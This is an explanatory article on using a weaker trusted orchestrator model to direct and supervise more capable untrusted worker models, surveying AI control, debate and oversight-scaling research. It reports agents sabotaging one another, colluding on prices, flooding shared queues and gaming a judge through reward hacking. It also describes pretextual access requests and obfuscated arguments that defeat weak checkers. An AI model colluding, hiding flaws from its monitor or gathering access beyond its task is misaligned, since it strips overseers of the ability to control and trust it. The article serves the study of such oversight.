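# Trusted orchestrator models supervising untrusted worker models

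## What is a trusted orchestrator, and what is it meant to prevent?

A trusted orchestrator is an AI model that manages a group of worker models. Its operators have good reason to think that it is not working against them, but they don't have that assurance about the workers. The orchestrator takes the overall task, divides it into parts, gives each part to a worker and decides which results to accept. In the version that interests AI safety researchers, the workers are more capable than the orchestrator.

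A trusted orchestrator would both manage and supervise other AI agents, combining an existing engineering practice with a safety proposal. Engineers already let one agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) lead several others, because large tasks go faster that way. Safety researchers study scalable oversight, which covers methods for a weaker person or model to supervise a stronger one.

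### The basic loop

A hypothetical firm sells booking software to hotels. A small orchestrator model runs its software operations (fixing faults, releasing new versions and keeping the servers up). It supervises 20 workers, each a stronger model than the orchestrator. Any worker can send the orchestrator requests for a larger computing budget or for access rights, such as permission to read the customer database or change the live system. The firm's engineers set the goals and read a weekly report.

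The engineers ask the orchestrator to halve page load times without raising the hosting bill. The orchestrator splits the task into parts: finding the slow pages, rewriting the database queries behind them, testing the new code, and releasing it. For each part, it picks a worker, writes instructions, and provides a context, which is the information the worker has when it acts. The context might be some code, the timings, and a copy of the database filled with invented guests. The worker returns new code with a short account of the changes. The orchestrator accepts the result, rejects it with reasons, or gives the part to another worker. Once it has accepted every part, it puts them together and reports to the engineers.

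Working systems follow much the same steps. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead agent that plans, delegates and combines results. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main agent does much of the work itself and uses subagents to search large codebases. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings.

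*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter version in which the orchestrator never works on the problem itself. It can ask a worker to try a specific approach, have a worker compare earlier attempts and write a better one, or accept an answer. When it accepts one, a separate verifier assumes the answer is wrong and looks for the reason. If the verifier finds one, its corrected answer joins the candidates and the loop continues. Workers have no memory of earlier rounds, while the orchestrator keeps the whole history in its context. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, this setup raised accuracy by 4.7 to 18 points over a single attempt, depending on the model. But the same model played every role in each test, so there was no capability gap, the difference in ability between workers and orchestrator that makes the safety version hard.

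### Planning, inspecting and blocking

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and that it requires continuous monitoring. An orchestrator therefore has to divide the task, assign authority and responsibility, and monitor the work, and a model that does one of these well may do another badly.

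Planning covers which parts there are, who gets them, and what information and rights go with each. It already has consequences for safety, because some parts are far easier to check than others. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof or formally verified code allows delegation without trust, whereas open-ended research needs either a worker one trusts or expensive oversight. They also note that a part which needs little context can go to a less trusted worker more safely. A careful planner would cut the task with this in mind. (Factored cognition, the proposal to build hard thinking out of many small steps that each need little context, takes the same thought much further.)

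Inspecting means judging the work that workers return and the requests they make along the way. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether output is "good" will rubber-stamp it. Its guide adds that the method assumes checking and producing are separable skills, so the verifier may miss problems when judging a piece of work is as hard as doing it. At the booking firm, the orchestrator can easily time a page, but it is much harder to tell whether the rewritten query will, once in a million requests, show one hotel another hotel's guests. The worker that wrote the query is better placed to judge that. The number of workers matters too. Management researchers use "span of control" for how many subordinates one manager can handle, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the limit for AI to depend on the task and on the relative abilities of everyone involved. A small model may not be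 able to read the output of 20 larger ones carefully.

Blocking means keeping a result or an action from taking effect. It depends more on the orchestrator's power over the worker than on its insight, because a refusal works only if the worker cannot go ahead without approval. The refusal must also come in time. An orchestrator can discard a drafted email, but it cannot recall one that a worker has sent. If a worker already has permission to change the live system, it may do damage before the orchestrator reaches a decision.

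Designers also weaken blocking for practical reasons. A verifier that disputed everything would keep Meng and Zhang's loop running forever, so they cap the number of acceptances at five, and the last one stands without verification. The cap is sensible when the aim is a better exam score, but in an organisation with untrusted workers it would let through whatever is still in dispute at the end. Anthropic suggests handing a stalled loop to a human as one alternative, which is safer but slower.

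### What makes a model trusted

"Trusted" describes what the operators know about a model. An untrusted model may be well behaved, but its operators lack the evidence to say so. According to the LessWrong post *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* (2026), people normally call a model trusted when they have strong evidence that it is not coherently pursuing long-term misaligned goals, and in practice that evidence is mostly that the model can't scheme very well. AI control researchers, who look for ways to use models safely even if the models are working against their operators, call review by a weaker trusted model "trusted monitoring".

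Trust in a model can rest on evidence about its aims or evidence of its weakness. Evidence about aims would be better, but it is hard to get, because a model with bad aims and enough skill would behave well whenever it thought someone was testing it. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected evaluations or adjusted their behaviour to them.

Weakness is easier to measure. In *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, Shlegeris (2023) proposed a test for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well for now in order to pursue other aims later. The tester writes a multiple-choice quiz about how a deceptive model should act and about the model's own situation (for example, what proportion of its code a person reads before running it), trains the model on part of the quiz, and scores it on the rest. A model that still cannot answer the questions is very unlikely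 to carry out such a plan. Shlegeris knew of no other reliable method at the time. A reader pointed out, and Shlegeris accepted, that the test assumes the model must think the strategy through in a single pass. A model with a private scratchpad could spread its planning over many passes.

Google DeepMind has published a full argument from weakness for one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that this model lacks at least one of them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers credit the argument with avoiding the harder problem of proving alignment, but do not accept that severe harm requires such stealth. Their counter-examples are accidents. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike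 crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. Neither accident involved stealth, only access to a privileged system while the ordinary controls failed.

These examples of accidents are relevant to an orchestrator, even if they may reveal little about sabotage, which somebody may be looking out for. A model's weakness is evidence that it will not plot, but not that it will do its job well. The booking firm's orchestrator approves releases to a live system, and one honest mistake in that kind of position brought down Knight Capital's trading.

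Trusting an orchestrator because it is too weak to deceive its operators also limits how large it can be. The more capable a model is, the harder it is to be confident that it couldn't deceive them. As Shlegeris observed, operators who sort their models by this test end up with smart untrusted models and weak trusted ones. The orchestrator has to come from the weak group. Weak models are also cheaper to run, which is one reason small orchestrators already exist. The workers come from the smart group, since otherwise the firm would gain little by using them, so the orchestrator is less capable than the workers it supervises. If the firm had solid evidence about a model's aims, the orchestrator could be as large as the workers, and the firm might well use the same trusted model for the work itself.

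*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, and gives each a rating, as in chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A guard 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven. The ratings are specific to each game, and a lead in general ability can produce a larger or smaller lead in rating, depending on the game. Engels and colleagues note that oversight would be unnecessary if the trusted model were the stronger one overall.

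The necessary capability gap between orchestrator and workers depends on how capable a model operators are willing to trust, and some developers set that limit high. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic argues that even its most capable models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is probably true for now but will become less so. He also notes that Anthropic concedes many of the report's other claims fail if this one does. An operator who fully accepted the claim could use a frontier model as the orchestrator, with hardly any gap between it and the workers. An operator who found the claim too weakly supported would have to use a smaller model, and nobody has shown exactly how much smaller.

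### Three dangers

The simplest danger is a single worker with an aim of its own. Economists call a version of this the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives, and the agent withholds information or serves itself. At the booking firm, the worker rewriting queries might ask for access to the real customer database, saying that made-up guest records don't reproduce the slow cases. That could well be true, but it could also be a pretext, and the orchestrator knows less about databases than the worker does. Still, there is only one request from one worker to check, and a good enough inspector could in principle find what is wrong with it.

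However, workers can also act with hostility without having a hostile aim. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Bad planning could cause a similar conflict at the booking firm. If the orchestrator tells one worker to speed up the pages and another to cut the hosting bill, the second may keep shutting down servers that the first has just started. Replacing either worker would not help,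 because the orchestrator's instructions conflict.

Collusion is cooperation among workers against the interest of whoever they work for. It can defeat the checks that a weak orchestrator would naturally use. An orchestrator that cannot judge how much computing a job needs can ask three workers for estimates and compare them, or have one worker review another's code. Both checks fail if the workers cover for each other, which they may do without conspiring. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game as sellers with identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they were given a private channel. They still matched prices to the penny without any direct channel, by watching the public listings. Three workers at the booking firm who could see one another's past estimates might similarly settle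 on a generous figure, and the orchestrator would mistake their agreement for confirmation. The agents in the game had a reason to keep prices up, so the result applies only to workers that gain something from a larger budget.

An organisation can also drift from its goal without any member intending it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each repeated its requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Copies of one model are prone to this because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a separate test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their shared code.

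At the booking firm, drift would look like routine administration. Each worker requests a tenth more computing every month than it used the month before, as a precaution, and keeps its old access rights to avoid having to ask again. If the orchestrator agrees every time, the firm's use of computing more than triples in a year, and most workers can reach most systems. No worker has lied or pursued any goal beyond finishing its job. The standard vocabulary fits this case badly, because Anthropic's risk report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation inside a model, one that a reasonable person with full understanding would find objectionable. Mowshowitz relays the researcher Nate Soares's objection that a model can bring about a misaligned state merely by being sloppy about launching subagents. Inspecting the workers one at a time would not help the firm much, because each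 request is reasonable and the problem comes from the combined effect of the orchestrator's approvals.

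## Can a small model direct more capable ones?

An orchestrator must be able to direct ordinary work before it can catch a worker asking for more budget than it needs. On questions with a definite right answer, small models have directed teams well enough for the team to beat its strongest member, but they needed training to do so. Untrained small orchestrators have had mixed results, and researchers disagree about whether the orchestrator or the workers limit the performance of such teams.

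### Training a small model to direct larger ones

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to direct much larger ones. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models, as well as three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters.

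Given a problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it writes an instruction in ordinary English, names a worker to carry it out, and lists the earlier answers that worker may see. For a programming problem, it might ask one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it in Python. Software then runs the steps in order, and the last worker's output becomes the answer.

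Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A plan scored 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right one. The Conductor wrote a group of plans for each problem, and the training algorithm gave each plan an advantage of (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores). If four plans score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, training pushes the model towards the first and away from the last, and the middle two have no effect. Training used 960 problems and ran for 200 rounds. By the end, the Conductor often had one worker plan, another write the solution and another check it, although plans earned no points specifically for including a check.

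On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Conductor's team scored 87.5%, against 84.8% for its best single worker. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the team led by only one point. Every model had its full reasoning budget in these comparisons. In a more tightly controlled comparison, the team averaged 61.9% on three benchmarks that were not part of its training, and the best worker averaged 52.3%. The team also beat workers that could revise their own answers over five turns, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. A 3-billion-parameter version of the Conductor learned to pick the same workers but scored lower, and Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker instructions it gave them.

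The Conductor writes its whole plan at once. In *ToolOrchestra*, by contrast, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that sees each result before choosing the next step, for up to 50 turns. It can search the web, run code, or call other models, from small mathematics specialists up to GPT-5. The reward combines accuracy, low cost, speed and the user's preferences among tools, weighted by how much the user cares about each, but a wrong answer always gets zero reward.

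On Humanity's Last Exam, the trained model scored 37.1%, while GPT-5 with only search and code tools scored 35.1%. Across that exam and a second benchmark, the trained model cost an average of 9.2 cents a question, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5. But most of the small model's score came from its workers. Before Su and colleagues trained it, the model, Qwen3-8B, scored 4.7% with only search and code tools and 30.6% when it could also call the larger models. Training added the remaining 6.5 points.

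A more capable model did not always make a better orchestrator. When GPT-5 replaced the orchestrator, with the same tools and models, it scored only 21.2% because it kept delegating work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 instead, which was expensive but worked better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 34.6% in the same role, so GPT-5's low score may reflect a quirk of that model more than a general weakness of large orchestrators.

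A result from October 2026 also favours training over size. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, trained an 8-billion-parameter planner that first divides the task without knowing which workers are available. A separate program then estimates how well the available workers could handle each part. The planner uses that estimate to choose, for example, between a single worker and a debate among several, and the program picks the workers. This system averaged 51.5% across eight benchmarks. An untrained 27-billion-parameter planner averaged 36.6%, which was worse than using the best worker alone (39.2%). Most of the gain came from dividing the task well, since the system still averaged 50.4% with a single worker on every part. The workers had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the study did not test a large capability gap.

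Wu and Lu also replaced all the workers with models new to the planner. Their system's score fell only slightly, to 50.2%, while their adaptation of the Conductor fell from 44.0% to 40.9%. This also matters for trust, because if new workers require retraining the orchestrator, its operators must check each time that their evidence for trusting it still holds.

### Does the planner or the workers limit the team?

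Two studies that used untrained orchestrators seem to give opposite answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed strong and weak models from the same company in teams of one orchestrator and three workers. They tested the teams on BrowseComp-Plus, where each question requires facts from several websites. The last column of the table below follows from the differences the paper reports.

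| Models | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% | 19% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 42% | 37% | 43% |
| Google | 23% | 18% | 37% |

In all three families, using a stronger model for the workers raised scores more than using it for the orchestrator, but only by two to five points. With about 100 questions and scores near 20%, each score has a standard error of around four points, so chance could explain any one of these gaps.

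The paper is better known for a more surprising claim, that Anthropic's models did better with a weak orchestrator than in an all-strong team. This claim is based on a chart that shows the all-strong team at 32%, ten points below the mixed team. But the paper's detailed results imply 43% for the all-strong team, which removes the advantage, and its limitations section reports that mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below all-strong teams on average. The claim is weak evidence that a less capable orchestrator can improve a team. OpenAI's and Google's models scored 13 to 14 points lower with a weak orchestrator.

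Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that the orchestrator was the bottleneck. They tested Qwen3 models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that call for tools such as web search. An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned step by step before acting scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter workers, 23.0% with 8-billion-parameter workers, and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter workers. With the largest workers, nearly 20 times the size of the smallest, the team answered one more question correctly. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same orchestrator scored between 7.9% and 13.3%.

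Turning on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator helped more than replacing it with a 32-billion-parameter one, which weakens the case for large orchestrators. When every model in the team reasoned and the workers had 8 billion parameters, the smaller orchestrator scored higher, at 24.8% against 21.2%. These teams' performance depended mainly on how carefully the orchestrator reasoned, and a small model could do that reasoning.

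The two studies' results may differ because their designs give workers different amounts of work. In Żywot and colleagues' system, a worker receives one short request, such as a search to run or some code to write, and replies once. The orchestrator decides everything else, so a more capable worker has little opportunity to improve the result. Kim and colleagues let each worker take three steps in a round, for up to five rounds. Their workers had to decide for themselves what to look up next, and a stronger model could do that better. If this explanation is right, the system's performance is limited mainly by whichever model does the hard reasoning.

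Żywot and colleagues' records of tool use fit this explanation. When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, it called its workers about half as often. It stopped calling them on a set of competition mathematics problems, so its high score there is not evidence about delegation. But the studies also differ in their models and questions, and neither ran the same models through both designs, which would test the explanation directly.

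If the explanation is right, the trusted orchestrator has to trade control of the work against use of its workers' ability. The booking firm's orchestrator can keep control by assigning only small, simple steps, but this wastes most of what its workers can do. Handing over the whole database redesign would use more of their ability, but the orchestrator would then have to judge decisions it could not have made itself.

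A single agent does better on some tasks than an orchestrator with workers. Kim and colleagues compared the two, giving each the same amount of computing. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, adding an orchestrator and workers raised the average score by 81%, from 0.35 to 0.63. On a planning game set in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, the same arrangement halved the average score.

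### A strong manager with a weak worker

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) tested the reverse arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong model, managed the cheaper GPT-5-mini to fix reported bugs in real software projects. The manager never saw the code directly. It sent the worker to investigate, read its reports, wrote a plan, and reviewed the resulting changes, with up to three rounds of corrections.

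A strong manager model and a weak worker model together fixed 62% of 200 faults, compared with 60% for the strong model alone and 51% for the weak one alone. Liu estimates that the strong model, the more expensive of the two, read and wrote about a fifth as much in the pair as it did alone. When the worker worked without direction and the manager only reviewed the result, the pair fixed 53%. Almost all of the manager's contribution came from telling the worker where to look and what to change.

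Liu also had GPT-5-mini manage another copy of itself. On a subset of 50 faults, the pair fixed 42% and a single copy without a manager fixed 44%. Liu concludes that management without a capability gap does harm, and describes a weak manager writing plausible but wrong plans that the worker then followed. But the difference is only one fault, and Liu notes that identical set-ups can vary by ten points on small samples. The safer conclusion is that adding a manager brought no visible benefit, even though the pair used about five times as much text as the single copy.

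Liu did not test a weak manager over a strong worker, the combination that trusted orchestration requires. The result for two weak models does not show how this combination would perform, because a strong worker might detect a bad plan and depart from it. That would probably help if the plan contained an unintentional mistake, but it would also mean that the worker, not the trusted model, was deciding what to do.

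### Directing is not yet supervising

Directing a worker means giving it the right job and information to produce a good result. Supervising it means finding out whether it is doing something it shouldn't, even when the result looks good, and stopping it. The booking firm's orchestrator could direct a worker well enough to halve page loading times and still fail to supervise it, if it doesn't notice that the worker has kept a copy of the customer database.

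Training rewarded these small orchestrators only for the first skill. A Conductor plan received the full reward for a right answer, regardless of what the workers did along the way. ToolOrchestra's cost penalty comes a little closer, since it would teach an orchestrator to avoid a worker that ran up large bills, but it would not teach the orchestrator to check what the money was spent on.

In its basic form, the Conductor finishes its plan before any worker starts and doesn't read what the workers produce, so any checking is done by other workers. This is a sensible way to get answers from cooperative models, but if the workers were untrusted, the trusted model would play no part in inspecting their output. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can read the previous answer and write a new plan, which raised the Conductor's average on the three unfamiliar benchmarks from 61.9%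 to 63.0%.

Both training methods also relied on known solutions to check whether the team had succeeded. A deployed orchestrator would not have these for a new task, such as the booking firm's database query. In ToolOrchestra, GPT-5 compared the team's answers with the known solutions, although it was also one of the workers.

The workers in these experiments were ordinary models trying to do what the orchestrator asked, and there is some evidence that orchestrators catch the mistakes such workers make. Kim and colleagues found logical contradictions in 9.1% of cases when an orchestrator combined the workers' results, against 12.3% to 18.7% for agents working alone. But a deceptive worker, unlike one making honest mistakes, could put flaws where the orchestrator was least able to check and write its report to conceal them.

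Orchestrators can miss even honest mistakes. Żywot and colleagues describe a case in which the model had the correct value of an identifier, but the orchestrator accepted a wrong one from a search worker. Another worker then used the wrong value to calculate a wrong answer. Recognising a good answer among bad ones is also hard. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) collected answers from seven small models and tried many rules for choosing between them, based on the models' agreement and past accuracy. For 79% of GPQA questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the best rule chose it for only 43%. The questions are multiple choice, so some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. The rules also never examined the reasoning behind an answer, and a model that read the answers might choose better if it could understand them.

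Past performance is also a weak guide to how untrusted workers will behave. Wu and Lu choose workers by their results on a fixed set of test tasks. These results are a reasonable measure of ability but not of good behaviour, since a worker may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Trainers could instead plant misbehaving workers in the team and reward the orchestrator for catching them, but none of these studies tried this.

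Commercial progress may not fill this gap by itself. The blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that advanced AIs won't have to solve alignment to manage their own subagents, because they can get nearly all the benefits of working together by using copies of themselves or models of similar ability. Such an orchestrator is at least as capable as the agents it checks, so ordinary oversight methods can work, and it avoids the harder problem of overseeing a more capable model.

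Research practice partly supports this. Kim and colleagues ran 260 main set-ups with the same model in every role and only 13 that mixed models. The Conductor and ToolOrchestra are exceptions, and the low cost of a small orchestrator gives companies a reason to build more like them. Companies also have a reason to pay for catching honest mistakes, because those make the product worse. They have much less commercial reason to pay for detecting a worker that delivers correct results while gathering access it doesn't need, at least until that access causes visible damage.

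## Can a weaker overseer catch a stronger worker?

Checking work is often easier than doing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Researchers who hope weak overseers can supervise strong models start from this difference. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) takes this idea from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs.

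The difference holds for only some of the booking firm's work. The overseer can easily measure how fast a page loads, but it can't easily rule out a rare leak of guests' details.

### Testing a claim by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover to find out whether the prover's claim is true. In a textbook example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell. If they don't, the friend has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person can be almost certain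 that the colours differ.

The method needs a secret the prover can't guess and a question that exposes a false claim at a known rate. An orchestrator can sometimes arrange both. If a worker claims its new tool finds every slow database query, the orchestrator can secretly slow down some queries and see whether the tool finds them. It could also question several workers separately, provided they can't coordinate their answers. But nobody knows of a similar question that would reliably expose code with a hidden purpose.

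A real verifier also makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is about a person checking a single model's answer, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the orchestrator makes a mistake in one check in 20. Even if every mistake favours the worker, a false claim has only about a 0.2% chance of passing ten checks. But if the mistakes make true claims look false, a true claim has a 40% chance of failing at least one of the ten. The orchestrator could accept claims that fail a few checks, but it would then need more checks to catch false claims as reliably.

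### Letting two models argue

Debate adds a second strong model with an incentive to find flaws in the first one's work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large code change, and a critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by working through it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which relies on a library (code written by someone else). The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The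 judge then only has to look up the version number, without having to understand the whole change.

In theory, a judge can decide a debate after reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation built from s logic gates, there is a debate that a judge can decide by inspecting at most log(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

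Experiments with real judges have been less encouraging, especially when the judge is an AI model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% partly because the researchers designed the experiment so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. When a single model argued for one answer, human accuracy did not improve.

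For AI judges, the effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These two models had less room to improve than the human judges, but Carro and colleagues also found no comparable gain in most of their other AI settings. These results are relevant to the booking firm because its orchestrator would be a weaker AI judge.

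Debate may be more useful while workers are still being trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a smaller judge, which did not see the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in how its work is scored. When the same model also acted as a critic and attacked the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

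Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The capability gap was also modest, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real flaws. An orchestrator that asks one strong worker to criticise another would therefore need protection from both.

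A truthful debate can also fail to expose misconduct outside the question being debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest, follow the rules and still reveal information they shouldn't. At the booking firm, a worker could win a debate about a database query by quoting real guests' records to another worker that isn't authorized to see them.

### Arguments too long to check

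Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a more basic problem, which they found by running debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show the judge where the argument failed. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

The problem arises, for example, when a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime although it is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten statements is false, but to find it the honest debater would have to work towards factorising the number,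 which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the dishonest one can divide it into ten smaller ranges and make the same claim about each.

The judge can't just side with the debater who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate in practice, since a judge might learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factorising it. But they believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 statements each when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favour the honest side.

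They conclude that judges may only be able to trust arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if there were one. Such arguments are either short or robust enough that only many errors could overturn them. If a worker defends a database redesign with a 1,000-step argument and one fatal error is confined to a single step, an orchestrator that checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

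Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the honest debater's task. A prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks one part and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. That part becomes the claim for the next round, and a human judges the last and smallest claim. After the opening round, the prover gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

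The estimator can win without finding the flaw, as long as it is suitably uncertain about where the flaw is. In the example of the large number, it can reply that one of the ten statements is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't find a serious mistake in that reply. Whichever range it picks will probably contain no factor, which makes the statement about that range true and the estimator's 90% only ten percentage points too low. After another division into ten, the error is one point.

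An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every question in its own breakdown of the problem and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A ten-step proof that fails if any step is wrong has ρ = 10.

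The protocol is meant to fail safely. If an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim on average, but an honest prover may lose when defending a true one. A firm that used the protocol would therefore sometimes reject good work because its justification was unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs could cover the mathematical parts, where arguments often depend on every step.

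The theorem also doesn't yet provide a practical method. Its bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each division, so ten parts give a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one can't be run because it requires the correct answers. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. Three later co-authors found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it by redefining stability.

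Even if training succeeded, the guarantee would apply to an average over many questions. Debaters would do best by answering correctly, but the judge might not be able to tell who was right in a given debate. This could help a developer train more honest workers, but an orchestrator also has to decide whether to approve a particular release.

### How the odds change with the capability gap

These proofs don't show how capable an overseer must be in practice. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with their game between a guard and a stronger opponent. They had models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role. As in chess, the gap between the guard's rating and its opponent's determines the guard's chance of winning.

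They then related these ratings to general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. If g is a model's general ability, its rating E in a game is:

- E₁, when g is below a minimum g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E₂, when g is above g₂.

Models on the lower plateau can't play the game at all, while those on the upper plateau already play perfectly, as competent players do at noughts and crosses. Between the plateaus, a model gains α rating points for each extra point of general ability. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

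The upper plateau helps a weak overseer, because an opponent gains nothing from ability beyond that point. Between the plateaus, the outcome depends heavily on the slope, α. Suppose a guard has a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the firm then replaces that opponent with a model 400 points more capable. If the opponent's α is 1, the guard falls 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If α is 0.25, the guard stays 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time.

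Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. If this worked, the booking firm could end up with a trusted orchestrator as capable as its workers. But every step has to succeed, and four steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 41% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

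| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from extra ability | Nested success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent through discussion and votes | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a model from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

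The figure for Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Better judges won more debates, while better debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may have known more of the answers, which would not help an orchestrator facing a question it can't answer.

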